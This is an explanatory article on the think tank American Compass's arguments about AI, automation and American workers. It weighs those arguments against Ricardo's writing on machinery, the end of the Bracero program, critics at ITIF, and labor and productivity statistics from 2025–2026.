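# American Compass on artificial intelligence, automation and American workers

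## What American Compass is and what it has written on AI and work

American Compass is a conservative think tank in Washington that works on trade, industry, labor, family and technology policy. Oren Cass, who had directed domestic policy for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, founded it in 2020 and is now its chief economist. Its stated mission is to restore an economic consensus around family, community and industry, and it wants to turn politics away from "growth for its own sake". Its staff hold that artificial intelligence (AI) could help or harm workers, depending on what businesses have an incentive to do with it, on public policy, and on how much power workers hold.

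Cass traces his doubts about free-market orthodoxy to the Romney campaign. In Bateman and Cass (2026), *Oren Cass: How Economists Failed America*, a podcast interview from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he recalls writing Romney a standard Republican briefing on trade. Romney said it was fine but asked what they were going to do about China. Cass looked for an answer and concluded that economists had thought surprisingly little about what such trade did to workers. Chris Griswold, the policy director, and Abigail Ball, the executive director, are the two colleagues who matter most for the writing on AI.

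The group is close to the second Trump administration. Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio both spoke at its fifth-anniversary gala in June 2025. American Compass' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts roughly three dozen people from its staff, boards and membership who took high-ranking federal posts early that year. An organization's account of its own influence should be treated with some caution, though the report also quotes Emily Brooks of The Hill, who wrote that the group's policies "look a lot like" ones Trump has enacted or considered. But Cass told Bateman that he would give the president a very mixed report card on turning his diagnosis of the economy into a long-term agenda.

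The annual report lists the Teamsters union and the asset manager BlackRock as sponsors of the 2025 gala, and Cass presents the pairing as a sign of American Compass's credibility as a good-faith actor. The Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, is also an interviewee in the group's main publication on technology. Individual donors belong to a Navigators Guild, which names only the members who give permission.

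### Work before consumption

Cass starts by asking what markets are for. He told Bateman that economists have treated consumption as the whole purpose, which makes the ideal outcome the most consumption for the least work. He sees consumption as one good among several, because people also want a vocation that lets them contribute and support a family, and many want to stay where they grew up. He held this view before he founded American Compass. In *Working It Out*, an essay and podcast from The American Interest, he blamed a focus on consumption for leading economic policy astray.

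The two standards can give different results for housing. Suppose the typical new house doubles in both size and price. A price index that adjusts for quality shows no inflation, because the buyer gets twice the house. But if builders no longer offer the smaller house, a family that could have afforded it now cannot buy at all. American Compass built its Cost-of-Thriving Index to capture this loss of affordability. Cass makes the same point about college, saying that more people go but that, by his figure, only about one in five pass from high school through college into a career that required the degree.

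Griswold applied the premise to AI in the foreword to American Compass' 2025 essays on technology. Some people expect AI to make work obsolete and a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone, working or not) to replace wages. Griswold rejects this as a basis for a healthy society. He thinks it repeats the mistake of accepting the loss of good jobs to globalization as long as somebody compensated the losers. The argument for compensation is that if a new technology creates more gains than losses, the government can tax the winners, pay the losers, and leave everyone ahead. In American Compass' *What AI Might Mean For Workers*, a discussion from the same collection, Griswold said he did not see how this could ever work, because it ignores what productive work does for a person's dignity and a society's civic health.

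His evidence is thin. The foreword relies on a passage by the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi, who draws on George Orwell. Al-Gharbi writes that unemployed people with enough to live on are often miserable, while rich people mostly choose to work, and those who don't work often suffer from anxiety, depression or addiction. But depression can just as easily be the reason a person doesn't work. And if even the rich usually choose to work, a modest basic income seems unlikely to make most people stop working.

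In *Work in the Age of AI*, Charlie Covit reports on a December 2025 conference at Harvard where Cass objected that the present safety net penalizes people who take low-wage jobs. If a benefit shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned, a job at $12 an hour adds only $6 an hour to the household's income. Cass would replace part of traditional welfare with a wage subsidy, which is public money added to the paycheck. A subsidy of $3 an hour would make the same job worth $15 an hour, and each additional hour would pay the full $15. He would still generously support people who cannot work.

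Cass and Griswold oppose cash that takes the place of a job. American Compass does not oppose redistribution as such, since the wage subsidy it supports is itself a taxpayer-funded transfer.

Cass also concedes much of the case against him. He told Bateman that material living standards are higher than ever, and that a massive expansion of redistribution has raised consumption at nearly every income level. Bateman also put it to him that houses are bigger, people live longer, and far more of them go to college. On this evidence, transfers do work, at least for what money can buy. Griswold, however, said in the 2025 discussion that nobody has ever really implemented the plan of generating a surplus and then sharing it out. Both men can be right if general benefits grew but little of the money went to the workers whom trade had displaced. In that case, the decline of factory towns suggests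 that help never came, so it is not much evidence that help would have failed.

The link between work and meaning is also looser than Griswold suggests. *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023), a Brookings Institution paper that reviews the theory and evidence, finds the relationship "far less clear than is commonly supposed", with large differences among today's workers and over time. In *The Dignity of Workers*, Griswold himself relays an account of jobs that offer little of what he values, in Amazon warehouses where handheld devices route workers away from one another and the newest workstations prevent even eye contact. Someone who loses such a job may lose little besides the wage. Griswold's foreword treats the quality of work as just as important as its availability, so he would presumably say that these jobs need improving. That is a fair answer, but it defends the jobs people ought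 to have more than the jobs many of them hold.

Other proposals fall between cash support and employment. Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference when their next job pays less, so they must be working to collect it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends designing and piloting it because AI's effects are uncertain. The economist Robert Litan estimates the cost of a related scheme in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. In Platformer's *An economist’s case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards doubts that AI will create a permanently idle class but still wants the government to fix the safety net. Skepticism about basic income crosses party lines, and in Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows*, Alex Jacquez of the liberal Groundwork Collaborative dismisses basic income as a response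 to AI.

The main question is whether enough jobs remain. A wage subsidy does nothing for a person whom no employer wants at any wage. In the 2025 discussion, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, offered a rough test. If a dollar spent on AI brings in five dollars of revenue and requires a lot of human effort, he said, the economy stays fairly normal. If it brings in a hundred dollars with almost no people involved, governments might want to consider taxing automation or subsidizing displaced workers. American Compass's case against compensation is much stronger in the first scenario than in the second.

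### The writings, from 2018 to 2026

In December 2018, before American Compass existed, Cass published *If the robots are coming for your jobs, it’s to help you* in the Los Angeles Times. He was then a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, another conservative think tank. The op-ed's argument is about productivity, meaning output per hour of work. In its example, ten people each make one widget a day, then their productivity doubles, so five people can make what ten made before. Cass points out that the improvement might come from automation, which means having a machine or program do a task that a worker did before, but it might equally come from better training, which nobody blames for destroying jobs.

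He also argued that most jobs mix tasks a machine can do with tasks it cannot. He used estimates, made about four years before ChatGPT, that only 5% to 10% of jobs could be fully automated in the coming decades. He therefore expected most technology to augment workers, helping them do more or better work without replacing them. He blamed the troubles workers did have on environmental rules, lax trade and immigration policy, and an education system built around college, and left out unions and shareholders.

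American Compass, then a new organization, built a labor program between 2020 and 2023. The program began with a September 2020 statement that conservatives should secure workers a seat at the table and continued through a June 2023 policy handbook. Its central idea was worker power, meaning workers' ability to win better pay and conditions through scarce labor, law or organization. AI became a regular subject in 2025. That May the group held a dinner on whether AI was a friend or foe of the American worker, and on September 24 it published its main statement on the subject, *For Whom the Machine Toils* (2025), a collection of twelve essays, interviews and other pieces.

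Cass's essay in the collection, *Two Cheers for Automation*, returns to the widget factory but draws a different conclusion. In 2018 he wrote that rising productivity is good for workers "regardless of its cause", whereas by 2025 he called it necessary but not sufficient for better outcomes. By then he had a theory of why firms might waste the gains. He and his colleagues blame financialization, by which they mean managing firms mainly to produce cash for shareholders instead of to invest and grow. Cass argues that a firm run this way treats a smaller headcount as a success in itself.

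Griswold's foreword makes the same shift, using the example of the economist David Ricardo, who changed his mind about machinery in 1821. Two staff policy advisers also contributed essays. Daniel Kishi, with Paul Cupp, writes about Southern states that used low wages to attract industry, and Mark DiPlacido writes about China's suppression of its workers' pay. Michael Lind of New America, who sits on the group's advisory board, argues that high wages push employers to raise productivity.

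Other contributors write about the workplace itself. Marty Manley writes about worker voice, meaning formal ways for workers to influence workplace decisions through unions or other bodies. He favors seats for workers on company boards, and works councils, which are elected bodies of employees that management informs and consults about workplace matters, including new technology. Germany and several other European countries combine such arrangements in a system called co-determination, in which workers share in running a company. An American version would have to comply with the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), the 1935 law on private-sector unions, whose Section 8(a)(2) bars employers from dominating or funding worker organizations. Jack Moriarty argues for employee ownership. Its usual American form is the employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), a trust that holds company shares for employees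 and usually buys them with borrowed money that the company repays. Ashwin Lalendran and Brent Parton write about training, and Cass interviews O'Brien about how unions should bargain over new machines.

Not all of these people speak for American Compass, and they disagree on basic questions about AI. Griswold said in the 2025 discussion that he was not yet convinced that "this time is different". Matt Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, thought AI could displace significantly more workers than the internet had. Clark said AI had reached in two years the level of adoption that took the internet five. Sigelman also raised the idea of long-term wage insurance, just before Griswold dismissed the whole approach of sharing out surpluses afterward.

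The group's later work has mostly applied the same position. At a Washington symposium hosted by Anthropic, Ball presented a proposal she had developed with Cass for an on-the-job training grant, and Anthropic listed it among policy ideas that merit further study. In the Bateman interview, published on February 6, 2026, Cass said that AI would spread slowly, as electricity and computers did, and that it looked much better for a typical blue-collar worker than for a high-end knowledge worker. He publishes his shorter pieces in the newsletter *Understanding America*, which the group folded into its online magazine, *Commonplace*, in August 2025. The free-market right has criticized these pieces. The Washington Examiner's *What Oren Cass's new essay gets wrong about the economy* attacks one that defends tariffs and looks back to the years when a single factory wage could support a family, and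 places his economics closer to the far left than to conservatism.

American Compass also writes on export controls for AI chips and on AI products in schools. Its main additions on work in 2026 were the survey *Why the AI Pessimism?* and a Labor + AI Summit. American Compass says the survey shows that Americans fear worse jobs.

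## The argument from economic theory and history

Griswold opens the American Compass foreword with David Ricardo, a member of Parliament and a founder of classical economics, who in 1821 gave up his belief that machinery benefits every class of society. Two years earlier he had assured Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. In 1821 he added a chapter to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* arguing that workers' fear of machines was economically sound. American Compass starts its own argument from this reversal, reasoning that a new technology can make a country richer and its workers poorer at the same time.

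Griswold quotes an example in which new machinery lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but customers want only twice as many, so half the workers lose their jobs. Ricardo had always accepted that this could happen. He originally thought that the capital that had employed those workers would still exist and that its owners, still wanting a return on it, would hire the same number of people to make something else. By 1821 he no longer believed that they had to.

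He explains why with an example. A capitalist owns £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to pay the year's wages. His workers produce goods worth £15,000, which restores the wage fund and leaves him £2,000 in profit. One year he has half the men build a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He consumes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for next year's wages instead of £13,000. He still owns £20,000 of capital, and as long as the machine and the remaining workers bring in his £2,000, he has no reason to care. The capitalist's income has not fallen, but total production, which supports the workers, has halved.

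Ricardo did not conclude that anyone should hold machines back. He wrote that he had supposed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but that real inventions arrive gradually. Cheaper goods also let owners save more, and he expected those savings to soon restore the demand for labor to its old level. American Compass agrees with him that machines can harm workers and that resisting technology is the wrong response.

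### Expanding output or cutting jobs

In his essay for American Compass, Cass imagines a factory that runs two shifts to make 10,000 widgets a day. A device called the Worker Augmentation Module then halves the time each widget takes, so one shift can make 10,000 widgets or two shifts can make 20,000. As in his 2018 op-ed, the improvement could come from a machine or from training. People tend to assume that a robotic arm will eliminate half the jobs and that training will double the output, though the arithmetic is identical. Someone also has to pay for the device, which may come from an American machine maker or from China. The technology doesn't determine how the rest of the gain is divided between wages and profits.

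But a factory cannot double its sales just by deciding to. Marty Manley, a former union organizer who also wrote for American Compass, points out that demand for solar panels rose sharply as they got cheaper, which created thousands of jobs, while demand for food barely rose as farming became more efficient, so the country needed fewer farmers. Cass blames much of the weak demand for American goods on trade. He thinks American consumers would buy far more of them if they weren't already buying cheap imports.

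Cass also offers a calculation to calm fears about the speed of change. If AI let half of today's workers produce all of today's output within 25 years, he writes, the disruption would be unprecedented, but productivity would grow by just 2.8% a year. The stocking arithmetic makes this less comforting, because jobs are protected only if output grows as fast as productivity. Output per worker doubles in his scenario. If total output grew by 2% a year, it would be about 64% larger after 25 years, and the economy would need roughly 18% less labor than today.

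The first condition American Compass adds is that firms must want to expand. Cass thinks financialized firms often don't, and he cites a July 2025 Wall Street Journal report on chief executives who are proud of shrinking their workforces. Wells Fargo had celebrated 20 straight quarters of falling employment, and Verizon's chief executive said the company was very good on headcount: "it's going down all the time".

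These examples show what executives boast about, but they don't establish that either company turned down a profitable chance to grow. Ricardo's case is also a problem for Cass here, because the capitalist in it has no Wall Street analysts to please. He earns an ordinary 10% and doesn't care how many people he employs. If Ricardo is right, profit-seeking alone can cause the damage, and reversing financialization would not prevent it. Cass partly concedes this when he writes that capitalism cannot deliver prosperity if the most profitable strategy is to employ the fewest people. His remedies are mostly meant to change what is profitable.

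### The pressure to invest

The second condition is pressure on firms to improve productivity, because, as Griswold said in the 2025 discussion, they can maintain or increase profits without doing so. Cass would use tariffs to make offshoring less attractive, immigration limits to cut off cheap labor, and employment rules to forbid strategies that depend on easily exploited workers. His example is agriculture, where employers used fewer than 50,000 H-2A seasonal visas in 2005 and more than 300,000 in 2023. In his view, growers who could not hire from abroad would have to buy machines and train people.

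Michael Lind gives the fullest version of the argument in American Compass' *High Wages and Technological Innovation*. He argues that high wages push employers to buy labor-saving equipment and give workers the money to buy what it produces. Ricardo had already described the first effect, writing that machinery often cannot be employed "until labour rises". But he and Lind disagree about America. Lind draws on the historian John Habakkuk, who argued that scarce labor and high wages pushed nineteenth-century Americans to mechanize. Ricardo thought cheap food gave Americans less reason than the English to use machines.

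For modern evidence, Lind cites a 2025 University of Zurich study, which found that when wages rose by 1%, firms adopted 2% to 5% more labor-saving technology, with larger effects in low-wage, routine jobs. He also cites a 2018 London School of Economics study, which found that a higher minimum wage significantly reduces the share of automatable jobs held by low-skilled workers. Both findings support his claim that higher labor costs lead firms to automate, but the second also means that the workers the raise was meant to help lost some of those jobs.

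His history has the same problem. When a federal minimum wage reached the South, large landowners replaced tenant farmers with equipment that a few workers could operate. The region eventually grew rich, but Lind does not say what happened to the tenant farmers. He also quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that scarce labor speeds up innovation when the technology replaces workers and slows it down when the technology complements them. This is a difficulty for American Compass because Griswold wants technology to create new tasks for people, while the pressure that he and Lind recommend does most to encourage technology that replaces them.

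Lind answers that displaced workers find other jobs, mostly in services that are hard to automate or offshore, such as nursing, plumbing and electrical work, and that unions should organize there. He cites work by the economist David Autor and colleagues, who found that 60% of workers in 2018 held jobs that had not existed in 1940. This is fairly good evidence that displaced workers get rehired, which Ricardo had stopped taking for granted. But the finding covers eight decades, and displaced workers such as typesetters needed new jobs much sooner than that.

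### Industrial Britain and the postwar boom

Cass's main historical case is early industrial Britain, where productivity soared while average height and life expectancy fell. He blames a political order that treated labor as expendable. Citing Carl Benedikt Frey's book *The Technology Trap*, he describes how factories hired children once machines required less physical strength, and children came to make up half of textile workers. Many were pauper apprentices who worked without wages, and adults had to compete with them. Cass writes that industry adopted steam and the larger machines that created good adult jobs only after laws restricted child labor. If so, regulation forced employers to adopt better technology, as his theory predicts. But his chronology is muddled, because he also blames the introduction of steam power for the earlier misery.

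Cotton weavers fit the theory less well. Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), a short summary from an MIT research center, describes how weavers gained when spinning machines made yarn cheap, then lost when power looms took over weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, note that weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, while cotton became one of the largest sectors of the British economy. Weavers did badly even though the industry had greatly expanded its output, which is what Cass wants firms to do.

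Weavers had little political power in either phase. The difference was that one machine supplied their raw material and the other did their job. A good deal therefore depended on the machine, although Cass writes that technology's effects are "almost never inherent to the technology itself".

Acemoglu and Johnson think the textile industry's experience probably changed Ricardo's mind about machinery, and the Stone Center summary states this as fact. The surviving letters and diaries suggest that his reading and conversations mattered more. According to the *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy*, he moved toward the new view while writing notes on a rival's book in 1820, and he told a friend that an objection raised at his dinner table had led him to reconsider. The same introduction shows that Ricardo's remark that machinery "never diminishes the demand for labour" comes from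 a letter to the economist J. R. McCulloch, not from the Edinburgh Review as Griswold's foreword says.

Cass and Griswold also reinterpret the Luddites, the textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Griswold notes that Britain made machine-breaking a capital offense and hanged two dozen Luddites in 1813. Cass says that the machines had been in use for years, that many of the protesters were expert at operating them, and that they wanted fair wages and had no other form of power. Cass's account fits the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, but it fits the Yorkshire cloth finishers less well because they attacked shearing frames that were replacing their craft.

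American Compass cites the mid-twentieth century as a positive example. Manufacturing productivity grew strongly, output grew even faster, and wages and employment rose together. Lind calls the era's low immigration a natural experiment. But unions were also at their peak, and trade was a small part of the economy. America also had the world's only intact industrial economy in 1946, as Matt Sigelman of the Burning Glass Institute said in the 2025 discussion. One can't tell from this period how much each of these favorable conditions contributed, because they occurred together and there is no comparison group.

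### The end of the Bracero program

The end of the Bracero program, which brought Mexican workers to the United States for seasonal farm work, provides a better test. The government ended the program in 1964, excluding almost half a million workers, with the stated aim of improving conditions for American farmworkers. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) assembled new data on farm labor and measured how exposed each state was to the exclusion. If scarcity raises pay, wages should have risen more in the states that lost a larger share of their workforce.

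The economists could not detect any such effect on wages or employment. Noisy data can hide a real effect, but in the earlier working paper, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) found that their data were inconsistent with the wage increase that standard theory predicts if farmers keep growing the same crops with the same methods. Farmers had instead adopted techniques that needed less labor and had shifted to different crops.

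Lind and Cass are therefore right that scarce labor brings machines, but they have less support for expecting it to raise wages too, at least by itself. Cass describes worker shortages as a signal that profits will depend on creating better jobs, but these farmers responded in two other ways. American Compass could reasonably reply that farmworkers, who had no protection under the NLRA and little ability to bargain, had few means of claiming a share of the gains from the new equipment. A factory with a strong union might have turned out differently. But that reply makes immigration limits much less important than bargaining power, and the Trump administration has been far keener on immigration limits.

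### Whether anyone can steer AI

In the 2025 American Compass discussion, Griswold said there was "nothing inevitable" about whether AI replaces workers or augments them. Jack Clark of Anthropic doubted that companies like his could do much to influence the outcome. He said they have some choice over which abilities to develop but cannot steer AI into particular parts of the economy, because it is a general platform that customers adapt to many different tasks. It spreads wherever it is valuable and easy to use. Programming changed quickly because a model's output is already working code, whereas a person who gets good gardening advice still has to move the dirt.

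Clark later softened this a little. He said that if change came very fast, the public might ask AI firms how far they could shift the mix toward augmentation, and that Anthropic had gone back and forth internally on the answer. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in saying that responsibility lies elsewhere. But Clark's argument doesn't really contradict Griswold, whose "we" included employers, workers and policymakers as well as AI labs, although it shifts most of the responsibility for steering to employers.

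Sigelman questioned the opposition between automation and augmentation because he analyzed labor market data and found the largest effects of both in the same jobs. He gave no figures, but the claim is plausible if AI takes over some tasks in a job and improves the worker's performance on the rest. In that case, a policy that favors "augmenting" AI and discourages "automating" AI would often favor and discourage the same tool. Employers could still differ in how they use that tool, and Griswold thinks worker voice would make a difference there.

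Clark raised his doubts about steering when Cass asked whether the government should ever slow adoption, given the damage rapid globalization had done. Nobody in the discussion was keen on slowing it. Clark wanted better data first, so that society could decide whether to slow or speed up adoption in particular professions. He expected programmers to move into other work fairly easily but was less sure about copywriters. He also warned that regulations that slow a technology tend to accumulate and become hard to remove, as he thinks happened with nuclear power. Sigelman said that slowing down would only give foreign firms an advantage, and pointed to how soon after ChatGPT China had produced DeepSeek. Griswold agreed that nobody should try to stop technological change.

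Ricardo made Sigelman's argument two centuries earlier. He wrote that a country that discourages machinery drives its capital abroad, where it employs no one at home. American Compass wants tariffs partly to make it harder to move capital abroad. It therefore has less reason than most to treat foreign competition as decisive in the home market, though tariffs would not help American firms that sell overseas.

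Manley argues that steering technology is also difficult because a tool's effect can change over time. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers doubled from about 300,000 in 1970 to around 600,000 in 2010. Then people began banking on their phones. By 2024 about 347,400 full-time tellers remained, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a further 13% fall by 2034, to roughly the 1970 level. Someone studying cash machines in 2005 would have had good reason to conclude, wrongly, that digital banking was safe for tellers.

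Travel agents followed a similar path, up to a point. The internet first helped them find destinations and then let customers book without them, and Manley says 70% of the jobs disappeared over two decades. Sigelman gives the same figure for 2000 to 2020 but adds that the workforce has since recovered to about 30% below its level at the start of the dot-com boom. The pandemic probably exaggerated the low point, but a forecast made in 2020 would still have been wrong in the other direction, overstating the losses. If effects are this hard to predict, it makes more sense to give workers a continuing say over how employers use a tool than to classify the tool once at the start.

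### The case for labor-displacing technology

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors rapid innovation, rejects the idea that policy should try to avoid displacement at all. ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* does not mention American Compass. It argues against *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), which sorts technologies into five kinds and calls only one, technology that creates new tasks, "unambiguously pro-worker". In this scheme, tools that make workers or machines faster have mixed effects, as do tools that let less expert people do experts' work, and automation is not pro-worker.

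ITIF replies that most progress has come from doing old tasks with less labor, and that by this standard nobody should have built tractors. If a robot installs electrical cable, society gets the cable and the electricians can produce something else. ITIF cites federal figures showing that about 66% of workers who lost a job they had held for at least three years were working again, as were 74.5% of those aged 25 to 54. Most of those in new full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. ITIF adds that many of the threatened jobs are dull or painful, and that the government should help people retrain instead of protecting their positions.

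The reemployment figures undercut the idea that displaced workers are usually shut out of work permanently. But a third of these workers had no job, though some had presumably retired, and the earnings comparison covers only people who found full-time work. ITIF also overstates its opponents' position. Acemoglu and colleagues write that automation is not "immoral or intrinsically undesirable", and they object that companies invest too little in the alternatives.

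Much of ITIF's criticism would not apply to American Compass. Cass complains that American industry automates too slowly, and he wants it to catch up with Germany, Japan and Korea in its use of robots. Lind is arguably closer to ITIF than to Acemoglu, since he welcomes machines that replace expensive labor and expects the displaced workers to find jobs elsewhere. The criticism applies more to Griswold, who quotes Acemoglu and Johnson approvingly on new tasks as the "secret sauce" of postwar prosperity and wants workers to push technology in that direction.

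ITIF's objection also applies to Cass's complaint about headcount. If a bank serves its customers with fewer people, the workers it no longer needs can work elsewhere, so its shrinking payroll is not evidence of harm to the economy as a whole. Cass needs to show that those other jobs don't exist or are worse. Acemoglu and colleagues support part of that case with their example of a robot that installs cable. If the robot does the entire task, higher demand for installation does not bring the electricians back, and their training in that task loses its value wherever they work next. This is a problem for Cass as well as ITIF, because his preferred solution is for firms to produce more, and installing more cable would only require more robots.

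## What labor statistics and opinion surveys show

Labor statistics can help show whether workers a firm no longer needs find other jobs, and how good those jobs are. In a September 2025 essay for American Compass, Cass used them more narrowly, to argue that AI had so far changed very little and that "assuming that AI is having no effect on anything" gave the most accurate predictions. He cited an unemployment comparison, a productivity forecast, employment at software firms, a Stanford paper on hiring and a trial of programmers.

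### Unemployment in jobs exposed to AI

The unemployment comparison comes from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank in Washington. In *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how closely AI's abilities match the work, and split them into five equal groups. Genetic counselors and financial examiners are among the most exposed, while dancers and construction helpers are among the least. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed group.

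They also found that workers in exposed jobs were not leaving the labor force more often or moving to less exposed occupations, and that employment in exposed industries kept growing. Unemployment was rising slowly among young workers and recent graduates, but it rose in exposed and unexposed jobs alike. One likely reason for finding so little is that few firms used AI yet. About 9% of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used it to produce goods or services, up from 5% a year and a half earlier.

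Cass reports the main result fairly, but Eckhardt and Goldschlag warn that it cannot show causes. Exposed workers are better educated and better paid than others, and they usually have lower unemployment. Job losses among construction laborers would produce the same gap even if AI were putting some office workers out of work. When Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the analysis with four other measures of exposure, unemployment rose slightly more among exposed workers on two of them, by about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points.

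The exposure scores may be the weakest part of the method. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* finds that single scores predict unemployment poorly, while a combination of them explains an additional 18% of the variation beyond what education, skills, season and region explain. EIG tried its five measures one at a time. Cass himself cites the Federal Reserve economists Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr, who compared ten-year-old predictions about automatable jobs with current ones and found no correlation between the two sets, or between the predictions and what happened. He uses this to make fun of the forecasters, but if nobody can predict which jobs AI will affect, sorting workers by such a prediction and finding no difference tells us little about AI.

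National unemployment figures can also miss a large change. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) points out that the pandemic's effect on jobs was immediately obvious, while AI's might be more like that of the internet or trade with China, which other economic changes can obscure. This should worry Cass more than most people, because his case against free trade is that economists looked at aggregate numbers and missed what was happening to particular workers and towns. He needs a reason to trust those numbers more on AI.

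In Bateman and Cass, the February 2026 interview, he said that technology doesn't shut things down overnight the way Chinese competition did, because firms need a long time to install it and then to get value from it. His essay gives a historical example: fifty years after Edison's first demonstration, fewer than one in ten American farms had electricity. But farms had to wait for power lines, while most offices already have what they need to start using a chatbot.

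### How fast productivity would have to grow

Cass also uses arithmetic to argue that AI's effects will be gradual. Tyler Cowen, an economist who is generally bullish about AI, has suggested that it might add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual growth, so Cass compares productivity growth of 1.5% a year with 1.8%. After 40 years, output per worker is about 12.5% higher in the faster economy. He calls this gain meaningful but too small to decide whether workers benefit from progress.

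The table extends his calculation. Its last column gives the share of today's labor that an economy would need after 25 years to produce today's output. A growing economy would need more, since people would be buying more.

| Productivity growth per year | Years until output per worker doubles | Labor needed after 25 years for today's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 47 | 69% |
| 1.8% | 39 | 64% |
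| 2.2% | 32 | 58% |
| 2.8% | 25 | 50% |
| 10% | 7 | 9% |

The 2.8% row is Cass's own scenario for an unprecedented disruption. For comparison, he cites the economic historian Robert Gordon, who has shown that American output per person has never grown faster than 2.5% for an extended period, even during the spread of electricity, cars and computers.

The 10% figure comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who proposed annual growth at that rate as proof that computers had surpassed human abilities. Cass concedes that technology might threaten workers if growth were that fast. The labor needed for a given amount of output would fall by half in less than eight years. Even if output grew by 5% a year, the economy would need half as much labor after about 15 years.

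Cass says almost no one expects annual productivity growth of 10%, but he doesn't say where between 2.8% and 10% the threat would begin. At 5%, output per worker doubles in 14 years, well within a career.

An economy-wide average can also obscure a very concentrated shock. Suppose AI took over the work of one in twenty American workers within three years, while total output stayed the same. About eight million people would lose their jobs, but annual productivity growth would be only about 1.7 percentage points higher over those years. Cass's arithmetic is correct, but it weakens his argument here, because the kind of damage he blames on trade with China can occur even when productivity grows modestly.

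### The economy in late 2026

Cass wrote that productivity in mid-2025 was exactly where the Congressional Budget Office had forecast at the start of 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT's release. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pandemic came in between and a forecast can be right when its errors cancel out. So few firms were using AI by mid-2025 that little effect would have been expected anyway.

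Newer figures mostly support Cass. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), a report on the same data, puts average growth since late 2019 at 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. Productivity growth has thus exceeded even the 1.8% that Cass used for a world with AI. But the faster period began before ChatGPT, and growth in the latest year was slightly below the period's average. The 3.6% in the headline is an annualized rate for one quarter, and the rate for the previous quarter was 2.1%.

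The same figures support Cass's other claim, that productivity growth alone doesn't guarantee gains for workers. Hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose 1.0% over the year, less than half as fast as productivity. Workers' share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is what one would expect if Griswold's worry about Ricardo were right, though the figures don't identify AI, financialization or anything else as the cause.

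Unemployment looks better at first, falling from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%, which is hard to reconcile with mass unemployment among office workers. Layoffs across the economy were little changed in September, at 1.6 million.

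The unemployment rate fell because the labor force shrank, not because more people had jobs. The number of employed people was about 123,000 lower than a year before, while the labor force had shrunk by roughly a million. Most of the fall in participation had come by January. Aging and lower immigration could both have contributed. Discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe none is available, explain little of the decline, since there were only 328,000 of them.

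Payrolls were essentially flat in November, after average gains of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Health care accounted for 30,000 of that monthly average, which fits Lind's expectation that employment will move toward services that are hard to automate. Financial firms, whose work is highly exposed to AI, have cut 129,000 jobs since May 2025. American Compass wants more factory jobs and more automated factories, and so far the jobs are coming faster than the automation. Manufacturers have added 117,000 jobs since December 2025, but their output per hour grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter.

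Cass's position changed little between the essay and the February 2026 interview, but his emphasis shifted. In 2025 he wrote that technology "invariably augments" workers and doesn't entirely replace the need for them. In Bateman and Cass he said that general-purpose technologies such as AI make entire classes of work irrelevant while creating other opportunities.

A Carnegie Endowment paper by Tawil describes patient, alarmed and excited camps in the debate over AI. The patient camp expects technical limits and the difficulty of reorganizing firms to delay AI's effects. The alarmed camp expects rapid progress and easy adoption, and the excited camp expects AI to create many new jobs. Cass agrees with the patient camp about the speed of change and is fairly close to the excited camp on new jobs, provided that policy is right. The 2026 data are more useful for judging the speed of change than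 job creation, and so far they support the patient camp's view.

### Entry-level hiring and programmers

Young workers are the main exception to this picture. Cass acknowledged a Stanford paper suggesting that AI was reducing entry-level hiring in software, but argued that graduates' troubles had been building for at least five years and reflected the failings of higher education. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen wrote the paper, using payroll records to track employment by age and exposure to AI. In the version published shortly before Cass's essay, they reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations.

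The records now run to about the start of 2026 and show a similar pattern. Headcount has grown more slowly among the youngest workers than among older ones, and jobs exposed to AI account for the slowdown. Employment has fallen in jobs where people use AI to automate work. Other economic changes could still be responsible, since firms that hired heavily after the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates might also have stopped recruiting juniors first. But Cass's explanation doesn't easily account for the difference between occupations. If colleges were simply failing their students, graduates should also struggle in jobs that AI can't do.

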